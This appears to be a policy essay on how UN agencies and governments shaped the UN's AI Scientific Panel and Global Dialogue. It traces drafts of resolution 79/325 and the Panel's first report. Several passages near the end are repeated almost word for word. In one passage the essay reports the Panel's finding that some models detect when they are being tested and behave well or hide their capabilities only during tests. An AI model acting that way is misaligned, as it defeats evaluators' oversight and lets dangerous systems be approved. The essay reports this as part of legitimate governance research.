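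Documents written by secretariat staff are better evidence that UN agencies want prominence than that they fight each other. In its March 2026 report to its governing council, ITU wrote that AI for Good was producing "viral moments" that raised ITU's visibility and credibility, including across the UN system, and it asked for more money. ITU clearly regards prominence within the UN as an achievement, since it reported this to the governments that fund it.

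ITU also presented its own meetings as part of the UN's new arrangements. It offered the summary of its 2025 AI governance meeting as an input to the Dialogue, which the General Assembly had created, and it launched an AI for Good commission in July 2026, the month the Dialogue first met. Both moves kept ITU close to the Dialogue, but they are weak evidence of turf competition, because governments had decided to hold the Dialogue alongside ITU's summit, and an agency that only wanted to help might have made the same moves.

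According to Oweke, governments responded to the rivalry by limiting the role of all UN staff. They wanted the UN to give the Panel administrative and logistical support, but to stay out of its working procedures and the content of its reports. They were also unwilling to make ODET the secretariat, and turned instead to the Inter-Agency Working Group, which had wider expertise. If he is right, competition reduced the influence governments would allow UN staff in general. Delegates can also ignore one official's advice more easily when a rival offers a second opinion.

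The limit on ODET was only partly effective, because its head went on to coordinate the Panel's staff. Resolution 79/325 left the arrangements to Guterres, so he could favour his own office without breaking the resolution, though putting one person in charge may also have been practical.

### What the rivals do together

Through the Working Group, ITU and UNESCO have agreed with other UN bodies on several texts, including ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI and the 2024 white paper. ITU reported in March 2026 that the group included over 60 UN bodies and had become a stable coordination mechanism. With the UN Development Programme, ITU and UNESCO also built the UN AI Resource Hub, a public database of the UN system's AI projects. The hub runs on ITU's AI for Good platform, so this cooperation also gives ITU some visibility.

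The database developed from a yearly survey in which ITU counted 406 UN projects on AI in 2024 and 729 in 2025. Some of that 80 per cent rise may come from better reporting, because bodies that want recognition for their AI work have an incentive to report it. The list could help officials find duplicate projects, but it doesn't give anyone the power to close them.

Most of these joint products are inventories or statements of principle, which bodies can agree on without giving anything up. Agreeing on which body will stop doing something is much harder. In 2025 ITU mapped over 100 of its own AI activities and assessed whether to expand, maintain or end each one. Its report describes dozens of them but names none that it would end. If a single agency finds this difficult, sixty agencies working by agreement are unlikely to find it easier.

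UN bodies also cooperate on particular projects. ITU and the UN's food agency are building an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho. ITU, UNICEF and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child led the drafting of a statement on children's rights and AI, which more than 60 partners endorsed in January 2026. Staff who compete for mandates in New York may still work together well on a farming project, so Oweke's account and ITU's can both be accurate.

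### Money, cuts and Washington

Guterres launched the UN80 reform in March 2025 to cut costs and overlap as major governments paid late or paid less. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, down from about $3.72 billion, and the UN abolished more than 2,500 posts. These cuts apply to the UN Secretariat, including ODET, but not to ITU or UNESCO.

| Body | Money | Staff | Position of the United States |
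|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | CHF 327.2 million planned for 2026 and 2027, of which CHF 226.4 million is member states' dues | About 780 | Supports its American head, but wants to bar it from work on AI governance |
| UNESCO | Roughly $900 million a year, including gifts | More than 2,000 | Leaves on 31 December 2026 |
| ODET | A share of the UN regular budget, plus gifts | Far fewer; it took over the envoy's office | Rejects centralised international control of AI and voted against the Panel's membership |

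ITU's published budget for 2026 and 2027 is the most detailed of the three. Dues from member states cover 69 per cent of it, so the agency has a steadier income than a body that relies on grants. But the agency has little room to grow. ITU's *Annual review of revenue and expenses of the implementation of the budget* (2026) records that the approved budget left CHF 6 million of savings to find.

Kim Eun-ju (2026), in *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합*, a Korean article on ITU's future, puts the draft financial plan for 2028 to 2031 at CHF 646.4 million, or CHF 161.6 million a year. Before inflation, that is slightly less than the current budget of CHF 163.6 million a year. ITU therefore needs gifts, cuts elsewhere or money left over from previous years to fund new AI work.

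ITU sought some of its AI funding from its 2025 surplus of CHF 11.44 million. In a document to the council, ITU staff asked to spend the surplus on one-off priorities in 2026 and 2027 instead of absorbing it into the regular budget. According to the March report on AI, its request for extra funding is in the same document. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, credits the surplus to tighter spending controls and AI translation, but ITU staff attribute it to one-off income effects and to spending not recorded in 2025. One-off money can pay for a conference or a pilot project, but not for permanent specialists.

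ITU also takes sponsorship for AI for Good. Its list of gifts for 2025 includes CHF 20,000 from Innovate Australia for that year's summit (ITU, 2026). A sum that small gives the sponsor little influence, but taking sponsorship gives staff another reason to favour events that sponsors like.

Kim, who held senior posts at ITU from 2000 to 2025, thinks the agency's members supervise it poorly. By January 2026, ITU had carried out 40.3 per cent of the recommendations it had accepted from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit between 2017 and 2024. The average was 81.2 per cent, and ITU came last of 28 bodies. Kim proposes requiring publicity-oriented projects, including AI for Good, to report their costs and results to the council. As a former insider, Kim may hold a grudge, but that would not affect the inspectors' figures. In principal-agent terms, the governments monitor ITU but often fail to make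 it act on the findings.

UNESCO faces the clearest loss. The United States rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. Its share of members' dues is 22 per cent, which is about 8 per cent of UNESCO's total budget because UNESCO also receives large donations. The withdrawal will make UNESCO's AI programme more dependent on donors and remove the government most likely to object to what UNESCO says about AI ethics.

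ODET depends more than the others on who becomes Secretary-General. ABC News reported that the Security Council held its tenth secret poll on 30 November 2026 without agreeing on a candidate. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour and 4 against, but two of the votes against her came from permanent members, which can veto a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had 8 votes in favour and 5 against, including one from a permanent member. Some diplomats expect a caretaker if the post is still empty in January.

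Grynspan heads the UN's trade and development body in Geneva, whose staff serve the commission that had drawn closer to ITU and UNESCO. If she became Secretary-General, ODET would answer to someone from the Geneva side of the dispute. Once in New York, though, she might see the dispute quite differently, since she would then be in charge of ODET.

### ITU's 2026 conference

ITU's plenipotentiary conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, was the best recent test of whether governments control an agency's AI work. Governments had submitted six proposals to change resolution 214. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the American proposal would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the name a September 2026 executive order gave to all AI in American government usage. It would also delete references to shared concerns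 and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) was uploaded on 25 October, fifteen days before the conference opened, according to the document's log. The other five proposals, which CircleID calls modest, came from African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. Kim reports that Australia wanted AI for Good to have more transparency, secure finances and closer supervision by the council.

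The European Union's position was closer to the staff's. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) endorses ITU's work on beneficial uses of AI, such as the AI for Good summits. But the EU also wants ITU to stay within its mandate, avoid duplicating other bodies and keep the basic unit of members' dues frozen, so even friendly governments were not offering the staff more money.

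The public record doesn't show which side prevailed in the disputes over ITU's role. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 governments attended the conference and 158 signed its Final Acts. The agreed priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability (the ability of systems from different makers to work together). But only authorised ITU users can read the provisional Final Acts, and the closing announcement doesn't explain how governments settled the disputes.

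If member states failed to agree on a revision, the 2022 resolution would normally stay in force. That would suit the staff, who have built a large programme under it. If the American prohibition survived, ITU would struggle to keep organising a UN dialogue on AI governance. The next Dialogue, in May 2027, should show whether ITU is still organising it.

In the same month, the United States supported ITU's leadership and tried to forbid part of its AI work. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, ran unopposed for her second term as head of the agency, and the United States won a seat on the council, which controls ITU's money. Fiona Alexander, a former American official, describes the Trump administration and Europe as cooperating at ITU despite their other quarrels. If staff had strong influence, we would expect an American head to have softened Washington's position on AI, but there is no sign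 that she did.

### Development, ethics, standards or safety

ITU gains most from treating AI as a matter of development and technical standards. Most of the member states that elect its head are developing countries, and training is popular with them and with donors. For example, Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the i.am Angel Foundation are partners in a plan for AI clubs in schools in five African countries. Companies that pay to be members of ITU's sectors care about technical standards because a standard can determine which products work with a network.

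ITU's output largely matches this framing. It organises its AI work into solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. It counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, although the total includes unfinished work and covers subjects such as image compression and speech quality. Its publicity uses broader terms. In July 2026 ITU said its summit week would drive efforts towards "safe and responsible" AI, but the activities in its March report are mostly about using AI or spreading access to it.

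Framing AI as an ethical issue suits UNESCO because almost any use of AI raises an ethical question. The eleven policy areas in its 2021 recommendation include UNESCO's own subjects of education, culture and communication, but also health, the environment and work, which other UN bodies handle. Treating these as ethical questions lets UNESCO advise on all of them without a new treaty. UNESCO also offers governments assessments of how ready their countries are for AI. These follow the recommendation, so here too the agency's work matches how it frames AI.

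ODET has most to gain if governments see AI as a political problem that crosses the agencies' boundaries. If they see it as mainly a matter of networks, schools or ethics, an existing agency can take charge of it, and UN headquarters has less to coordinate. The AI office that the advisory body proposed depended on the first view, as does ODET's present role.

These bodies have much less to gain from working on safety, in the sense of preventing catastrophe. An organisation that claimed this area would need scarce and expensive specialists, access to AI companies and the cooperation of the United States. It would also have little to show donors who want measurable results. UNESCO's recommendation includes safety and security among its ten principles and says that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI. But it treats these as standards of good conduct and gives UNESCO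 no means of testing a dangerous system.

The fact that no government had told ITU to work on catastrophic risk could explain this gap just as well as staff incentives do. One way to separate the two explanations is to look at what ITU has taken on beyond the telecommunications work at the centre of resolution 214. Its staff now run projects on food, health, natural disasters and children's rights, and teach a course on AI governance whose first edition drew participants from 33 countries. During the Doha conference, ITU and the presidency of that year's climate conference launched a pledge on AI's energy use and emissions (ITU, 2026).

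None of the activities in the March report deals with engineered pathogens or loss of control over AI. The closest are draft standards on security threats and identity management for AI agents, which could help people track what the agents do, and a study by ITU's academic advisers that covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. Staff evidently had room to expand, and mostly expanded into subjects that governments, partners and donors already liked. This is some evidence that officials' incentives steer them away from catastrophic risk, though ITU has little expertise in pathogens and had good reasons to leave them to others.

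## Did officials or governments write the rules for the UN's AI panel and dialogue?

What ITU's members agreed in Doha is not yet public, but the diplomats who negotiated resolution 79/325 published their drafts as they went. If UN bodies influenced the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue, the changes between drafts might show some of that influence.

The President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, as co-facilitators of the talks. They chaired the meetings and issued each draft. In December 2024 they quoted the Global Digital Compact's instruction that the Dialogue take place "in the margins of existing relevant United Nations conferences and meetings" (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández 2024). They met governments three times and outside groups once before issuing the first complete text, the zero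 draft. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) then lists five readings of that draft and three of its first revision, rev1.

The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, were diplomats, so UN officials could influence the drafts only by advising them or by persuading a delegation. When the two sent out rev2, they said they had worked from governments' edits and from "bridging proposals" on points of disagreement, but they didn't say who had written those proposals (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). The Group of 77 later said it had offered some. UN staff may have written others, since they often draft compromises for the chairs they advise.

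Comparing drafts can show when a phrase was added or removed. It can also make some explanations unlikely, since a UN body would hardly ask for a clause that reduced its funding or standing. But it rarely identifies who asked for a change. A government can propose wording that an agency suggested to it, and an agency can lobby for something that governments would have done anyway. A phrase may also disappear because a delegation gave it up to win something elsewhere. Published comments and the speeches at adoption help a little, although the speakers wanted to make their own governments look good.

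The first public outline was the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), a business association, reprinted the zero draft's 23 operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly decides or requests something, with its own comments. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) summarises rev1. The UN published rev2, rev3 and rev4 in full under the title *Terms of Reference and Modalities*. Rev5 followed on 1 August, and the President of the Assembly circulated it with a final draft later that month, according to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). The last row of the table covers all changes after rev4.

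| Version (2025) | Staff support | Panel's task | Military AI | What governments would agree | First full Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A secretariat within the UN, coordinating with UN agencies | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; "horizon scanning"; "early warnings" | Not mentioned | Non-binding outputs | Beside a UN meeting; New York and Geneva both mentioned |
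| Zero draft, 19 March | A secretariat drawing on ODET, ITU and UNESCO | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | Not in the operative paragraphs | Nothing beyond a co-chairs' summary | New York, September 2025 |
| Rev1, 15 May | Same three bodies | Opportunities, risks and impacts, from existing research | Not in CADE's summary | Assembly declaration in years when the Dialogue meets in New York | ITU's 2026 summit, though CADE also reports a 2025 start |
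| Rev2, 4 June | No body named; existing resources only | As rev1, but "non-prescriptive" | Opening lines describe the Compact as non-military | A chapter in the review of the Compact | ITU's 2026 summit, after a side event in September 2025 |
| Rev3, 24 June | Adds the Inter-Agency Working Group | As rev2, but "evidence-based" | Resolution "does not touch" military AI | An Assembly resolution before the review | As rev2 |
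| Rev4, 17 July | As rev3 | As rev3 | Limit extends to the work of the Panel and the Dialogue | A negotiated declaration | As rev2, with an "informal meeting" replacing the side event |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As rev3 | As rev3 | As rev4 | Consultations on "common understandings" | As rev4 |

### Who would serve the Panel and the Dialogue

In the zero draft, the co-facilitators asked the Secretary-General to "operationalize a Secretariat" that drew on ODET, ITU and UNESCO. They kept the three names in rev1 but removed them in rev2, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In rev2 they requested only "appropriate Secretariat support" within existing resources. Twenty days later, in rev3, they added the Inter-Agency Working Group, and that wording stayed in the final text.

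This change fits rivalry between UN bodies better than the others do. ODET was removed from the text for good, while ITU and UNESCO returned indirectly, as the Working Group's leaders. The sequence also matches Oweke's account, in which UN bodies lobbied and governments did not want ODET as the secretariat. But if ITU and UNESCO were lobbying, they ended up with less than they had in March, when the draft named them directly.

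Governments also had a financial reason to change the clause. The UN had launched its cost-cutting reform in the same month as the zero draft. Hosein Badran soon pointed out on a mailing list of ICANN (2025), the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, that a new forum would need new money and that the source was unclear. ODET was a doubtful host on financial grounds. It had secured only a handful of posts, and in December 2024 a UN budget committee had wanted some of its functions clarified, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* (2025). No UN body would have wanted the phrase "within existing resources", so it probably came from governments, or from co-facilitators who knew what governments would pay for.

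The costs that officials could estimate were small. At the adoption meeting, a member of the Secretariat gave figures of $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). These figures left out travel, which donors would have to fund, and the meetings, which officials could not cost until the dates and format were fixed. The British delegate regretted that governments were deciding without knowing the full cost. Governments that were already cutting posts might well refuse a new secretariat on principle, even if its first year looked cheap.

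The names could have disappeared through compromise, without any lobbying. In Article 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), seven campaign groups and three individuals objected that the zero draft named three UN bodies and gave the human rights office no defined role. Once a draft names some bodies, supporters of the others have a reason to complain. Dropping the list ended that argument, and the co-facilitators could then refer to a group of more than 50 bodies to mention the agencies without choosing among them.

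Rev3 also barred UN employees from sitting on the Panel, which UN staff are unlikely to have asked for. The rule prevents a repeat of Gill's double role in the Secretary-General's earlier advisory body. The ban and the budget limit suggest that governments were wary of UN officials in general, which would make it harder for any one body to win a larger role. Rivalry probably contributed to the removal of ODET's name. The main evidence is the account of Oweke, who took part in the talks. But cost explains the weaker secretariat better than rivalry does.

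### Why the Dialogue first met beside ITU's summit

The zero draft scheduled the first Dialogue for New York in September 2025 and the next for Geneva in 2026. By rev2, the September event had become a side event, and the first full Dialogue was to meet alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. ITU therefore gained the opening meeting of a process that might otherwise have centred on New York, where ODET is based.

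The timetable alone could have caused this. Governments were still reading the zero draft in mid-May and did not adopt the resolution until 26 August, which left about a month to organise a global meeting. Article 19 and its co-signatories had also asked for a venue such as Geneva, because campaigners from poorer countries might face risks in New York. Developing countries had another reason to prefer a joint event, since a small ministry could send one person to both meetings.

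ITU did not need to lobby for the Dialogue to be held alongside its AI for Good summit. The Compact had already tied the Dialogue to an existing UN meeting, and AI for Good was an obvious choice in Geneva. ITU's staff may have had most of their influence years earlier, when they started the summit. Under the adopted text, the Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, where the next one will be held beside a UN forum on science and technology. The alternation looks like an ordinary bargain, and it gives ITU no permanent claim to host the Dialogue.

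### What the Panel would study

In the elements paper, the co-facilitators proposed that the Panel conduct horizon scanning, a regular search for developments that could matter later, and give "early warnings" about fast-moving AI technologies. They left both phrases out of the zero draft but still asked for assessments of AI's "capabilities". Rev1 also omitted that word, and from then on the Panel's job was to synthesise and analyse existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts.

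These deletions matter more for catastrophic risk than any others in the negotiation. Much of the danger comes from what a system can do, and a warning is most useful before anyone has used that ability.

ICC had asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not do new research, and the later drafts moved in that direction. But ICC's suggested rewrite kept the word "capabilities", so that kind of business pressure does not explain the word's removal. There is also little sign that developing countries wanted the warnings removed. On 14 March, when the elements paper still contained them, the Group of 77 (2025) called the paper a good foundation for discussion, though it may still have disliked parts of it.

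Pressure from UN bodies is also a weak explanation. ITU, UNESCO and ODET have not publicly asked for a modest Panel, though an agency that publishes its own reports on AI might prefer one. UN officials are more likely to have helped add the words. The Secretary-General's advisory body, which Gill's office served, had recommended in 2024 that a scientific panel survey AI's capabilities as well as its risks. But the co-facilitators presented the elements paper as a summary of what governments had said in January and February, so the wording may have come from a delegation.

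Governments had asked for assessments of impact, risk and opportunity in the Compact, and the shorter list in rev1 is almost the same. Negotiators who can't agree on an extra word often go back to wording that everyone has already accepted. If that happened here, early warnings could have been dropped without strong opposition, because it would have been enough for one or two delegations to find the phrase too ambitious. A government with large AI companies might easily have been among them, though none has said so in public.

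The deletions did not stop the Panel from issuing thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, and it discussed capabilities in its first report. But it has no instruction to warn governments between yearly reports, and a dangerous capability that appears a month after one report could spread widely before the next. The adopted text also gives the Panel little formal access to the people who would notice such a capability first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed an industry advisory council that included AI developers to report on "developing risks and trends". Governments agreed only that the Panel could consult outside experts informally.

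### Military AI

The exclusion of military AI became stricter over three drafts. In rev2 it was only part of a description of the Compact. In rev3 the resolution itself did not "touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes, and in rev4 the exclusion also covered the work of the Panel and the Dialogue.

Governments appear to be responsible for the clause that keeps the panel and the dialogue out of military matters. ODET, ITU and UNESCO had no military programmes to protect. The disarmament office might have wanted to keep the subject to itself, or might have welcomed scientific help, but there is no sign that it tried to influence the clause. Russia's delegate told the Assembly that both bodies must stay strictly outside the military field, because talks on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission already dealt with the main questions. He also praised the co-facilitators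 for taking governments' approaches into account. No other delegate who explained a position that day objected to the limit, so other military powers may have been content to let Russia argue for it.

The clause may have appeared as a compromise, since rev2 only repeated how governments had described the Compact, but that doesn't explain why the wording kept getting stronger. In mid-June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. If a model can design a pathogen, for example, the Panel seems able to consider its use by a criminal but not by a state weapons laboratory, though the scientific question of what the model can do is the same. The resolution has no rule for such cases, so the Panel has to decide how close to military uses its work can come.

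### From a resolution to "common understandings"

Governments argued longest over what they would have to agree on at the end of each Dialogue, and that clause changed in every public version. In the zero draft, the co-chairs of each Dialogue would only write a summary. In rev1 the co-facilitators added a declaration for the Assembly to adopt whenever the Dialogue met in New York, and in rev2 they replaced the declaration with a chapter on AI in the review of the Compact.

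The Group of 77 and China then said they could not support rev2, Global Partners Digital reported on 17 June. They wanted arrangements that gave governments the leading role and helped developing countries write their own AI policies. A week later, in rev3, the co-facilitators proposed a full General Assembly resolution on AI governance. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), they also doubled the Panel's updates to the Assembly to two a year. They expanded the passages on capacity-building, meaning training, equipment and other help that lets countries do something for themselves. Given the timing, developing countries very likely caused these changes.

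The proposed resolution was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). In rev4 the co-facilitators reduced it to a declaration. They sent out rev4 on 17 July under a silence procedure, meaning the text would go forward unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). They issued rev5 two weeks later, so at least one delegation had evidently objected.

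Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". This fell between what the United States and the Group of 77 wanted. The American delegate told the Assembly that even common understandings were unnecessary and would make frank discussion harder. The Iranian delegate complained that governments had largely disregarded the Group of 77's priorities, including a negotiated outcome every two years. Campaign groups and ICC had also opposed negotiated texts. Article 19 and its co-signatories feared duplication and wanted outsiders to keep a role, while ICC did not want the Dialogue to turn into arguments over wording.

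UN officials would probably have gained from stronger versions of this clause, because a regular negotiated declaration needs staff to run meetings and prepare papers and drafts. If officials had been driving the clause, we would expect it to grow, but it grew when the Group of 77 pushed and shrank when others pushed back. General Assembly resolutions don't generally bind governments, so retreating from a resolution made little legal difference. It did reduce the political weight of the outcome, and it left governments freer to say in 2027 that they had never agreed on which dangers matter most.

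It is harder to tell whether officials or governments were behind the new capacity-building paragraph in rev3. The paragraph gave UN agencies a part in AI training, research and advice, which rev4 softened to encouragement. ITU and UNESCO benefited, because both run AI training and can now cite a General Assembly resolution when they ask donors for money. But developing countries had been demanding this kind of help, so the same wording would probably have appeared whether or not the agencies had lobbied for it.

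### The Secretary-General's list and the vote

UN officials gained real power over who sits on the Panel. In the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to run the Panel, while the General Assembly elected 40 advisers. ICC liked the small group of experts, while Article 19 and its co-signatories feared that the elected advisers would let governments neutralise the Panel's findings. In the first revision, the co-facilitators proposed an appointment committee, with half its members elected by governments and half chosen by the Secretary-General. In the second, they dropped the committee and asked the Secretary-General to recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint.

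Governments won back some control. Negotiators dropped the word "closed" in rev3, and after rev4 they restored a promise to consider member states' nominations and a limit of two members per nationality. The British delegate insisted that this limit gave no country a right to a seat. The Iranian delegate still thought member states should have had firm authority over the selection. Letting the Secretary-General choose the members and the Assembly approve them partly satisfied both the governments that wanted independent scientists and those that wanted a say, so it makes sense as a compromise even if nobody in the Secretariat asked for it.

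The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Argentina disassociated itself from the whole text, letting it pass but recording that it did not accept it. The United States did the same for the references to gender and the UN's development goals, though its delegate thanked the co-facilitators for steering the text to consensus.

American opposition was much stronger on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the Panel. The American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not record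 a vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Group of 77 (2026) regretted the call for a vote.

Governments voted on the 40 names as a single list, much like a take-it-or-leave-it text, which gives its drafter the most power. Ukraine objected to one expert, a Russian nominee. Ukraine's delegate said he managed a leading Russian state bank. There was no separate vote on him, so Ukraine abstained on the whole list. Guterres's choice was still limited because he needed the support of developing countries, which hold most of the votes. The Group of 77 credited him with trying to represent all regions.

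The United States helped to keep the resolution weak and then rejected its first result, so softer wording did not win lasting American support. Its vote did not change who joined the Panel, but its opposition could matter more when governments review the Compact. The zero draft would have required the Assembly to review the Panel and the Dialogue during that review. Under the wording used since rev3, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether they continue.

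## Have officials steered what the panel and the dialogue say about catastrophic risk?

At the launch, Ressa told reporters that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations' automatically generated transcript. Over three months the members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Forty people with other jobs can't write a report sentence by sentence in online meetings, so a few people must have done most of the writing. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), the record of a meeting held before the Panel started work, lists a "small and empowered core writing team" among the features of effective scientific panels. If the writers were all members, the assistants may only have tidied the prose, but if they included assistants, the assistants had real influence over emphasis. Nobody has published the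 drafts, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

Officials had no power to approve the Panel's text. The UN describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and states that the Panel's findings don't go through UN review. Governments couldn't approve the text either, which is unusual. They do approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, and Bengio told reporters that people who had seen the political wrangling over those summaries had advised his Panel to keep science and policy apart.

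Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for much of this work, in money or in kind. If donors had bought seats, we would expect their nationals to be over-represented. Germany has two members, the most the resolution allows, but so do China and the United States, whose governments are not listed as donors. Japan and Spain have one each.

### What the Panel wrote

The warning about catastrophic outcomes appears in one of about a dozen paragraphs in the executive summary. Four or five deal largely with unequal access to AI, countries' capacity to use and govern it, or the investment they need. The body of the report begins with eight main findings. Two of these, on testing and on AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision), cover loss of control, and three cover uneven access and capacity. Overall, the Panel gave more space to development than to catastrophic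 risk.

The Panel wrote directly about loss of control, putting it first among nine points about agents. It said that the risk grows as people give systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage it adequately. One reason is that some models can tell when they are being tested. They may behave well only during the test, or hide what they can do, so evaluators could approve a dangerous system. The Panel also described a feedback loop in which developers use AI to write most of their new code, reportedly 75 per cent. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, leaving less time to learn how to control the results.

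That part of the report ends by calling for rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting, so that society doesn't build and deploy "systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". This is close to a policy recommendation, which the Panel isn't supposed to make. An official who wanted to tone down the report could have objected to the sentence on those grounds, but it stayed in.

The Panel also gave about two pages to the newest AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It reported that one model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and that developers had responded by restricting access to such models. The same ability helps defenders find and repair flaws first. The Panel pointed out that companies set their own limits on releasing such models, with no outside verification.

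Engineered pathogens received much less space. The Panel listed their malicious use among seven areas where it couldn't yet draw confident conclusions. The simplest explanation is that the evidence was thin, as the Panel said, though drafting assistants might have preferred to avoid such a frightening subject.

We can trace one limit on this part of the report to governments, whose resolution barred military subjects. The resolution didn't explain how the ban applied to technology with both civilian and military uses, so the Panel had to decide. It kept the use of chemical and biological technologies by criminals and other private groups within its scope, but excluded such use where it concerns the military domain, citing the resolution. No comparable statement links any gap in the report to UN staff.

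Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and gave another explanation for its moderate overall tone. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Claims about future loss of control are among the most contested in the field, so we should expect a consensus report to give them less space than Bengio would have alone, whoever did the drafting.

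Governments had little direct say in what the Panel wrote after the General Assembly approved Guterres's list of 40 experts in February 2026, but they spoke for themselves at the Dialogue in July. UN staff served both, so one way to look for staff influence is to trace a finding from the Panel's report to the Dialogue. The most useful finding to trace is the Panel's warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

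### Who chose the Panel's members and who served them

Staff probably had their best opportunity to steer the Panel before it existed. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Staff of ITU, ODET and UNESCO screened them before Guterres recommended 40, about one applicant in 65. The criteria were outstanding expertise, then a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, with some weight for government nominees. Hundreds of applicants probably met criteria this broad, so the reviewers had a lot of discretion. The FAQ doesn't explain how they narrowed the list.

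The officials who screened applicants for the Panel evidently didn't try to keep catastrophic risk out of its work, because the list included Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists best known for warning about it. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of research on these dangers. When the Panel first met on 3 March 2026, its members elected him co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. It is much less clear that the officials promoted the subject, because Bengio has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and leaving him out would have been hard to explain.

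Companies might also try to influence the Panel, since some of its members come from the private sector. The UN requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could conflict with their work. The FAQ doesn't mention publishing these disclosures, so outsiders may have no way to check them.

Gill coordinated the Panel's staff, although governments had taken ODET's name out of the resolution. None of the eight ODET officials under him had the job of writing the report. The nine rapporteurs had more opportunity to shape the content, because recording a long discussion means choosing which remarks to write down. No rapporteur came from the World Health Organization or the disarmament office, the two bodies with the most obvious expertise in biological threats. The ban on military subjects may explain the disarmament office's absence.

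The three drafting assistants from the United Nations University had the best opportunity to influence the wording. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI records that they answered to it on content but had to keep to the secretariat's timelines and share their work with the secretariat. ODET's officials could therefore probably read drafts, though there is no sign that the officials asked for changes.

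The assistants had little time. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations' automated transcript. Over three months the members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Forty people with other jobs can't write a report sentence by sentence in online meetings, so a few people must have done most of the writing. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), the record of a meeting held before the Panel started work, lists a "small and empowered core writing team" among the features of effective scientific panels. If members formed that team, the assistants may only have tidied the prose. If the assistants were part of it, they influenced what the report emphasized. Successive drafts would show which is closer to the truth, but the Panel published only the final text.

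Neither UN officials nor governments had the power to approve the Panel's text. The UN describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and states that the Panel's findings don't go through UN review. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summaries line by line. Bengio told reporters that people who had seen the political wrangling over those summaries had advised his Panel to keep science and policy apart.

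Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported this work with money or in kind. The panel's membership does not suggest that donors bought seats for their nationals. Germany has two members, the most that the resolution allows, but so do China and the United States, whose governments are not listed as donors. Japan and Spain have one each.

### What the Panel wrote

The report gives more space to development than to catastrophic risk. The warning about catastrophic outcomes appears in one of about a dozen paragraphs in the executive summary, while four or five others deal largely with unequal access to AI, countries' capacity to use and govern it, or the investment they need. The body of the report begins with eight main findings. Two of them, on testing and on AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision), cover loss of control, and three cover uneven access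 and capacity.

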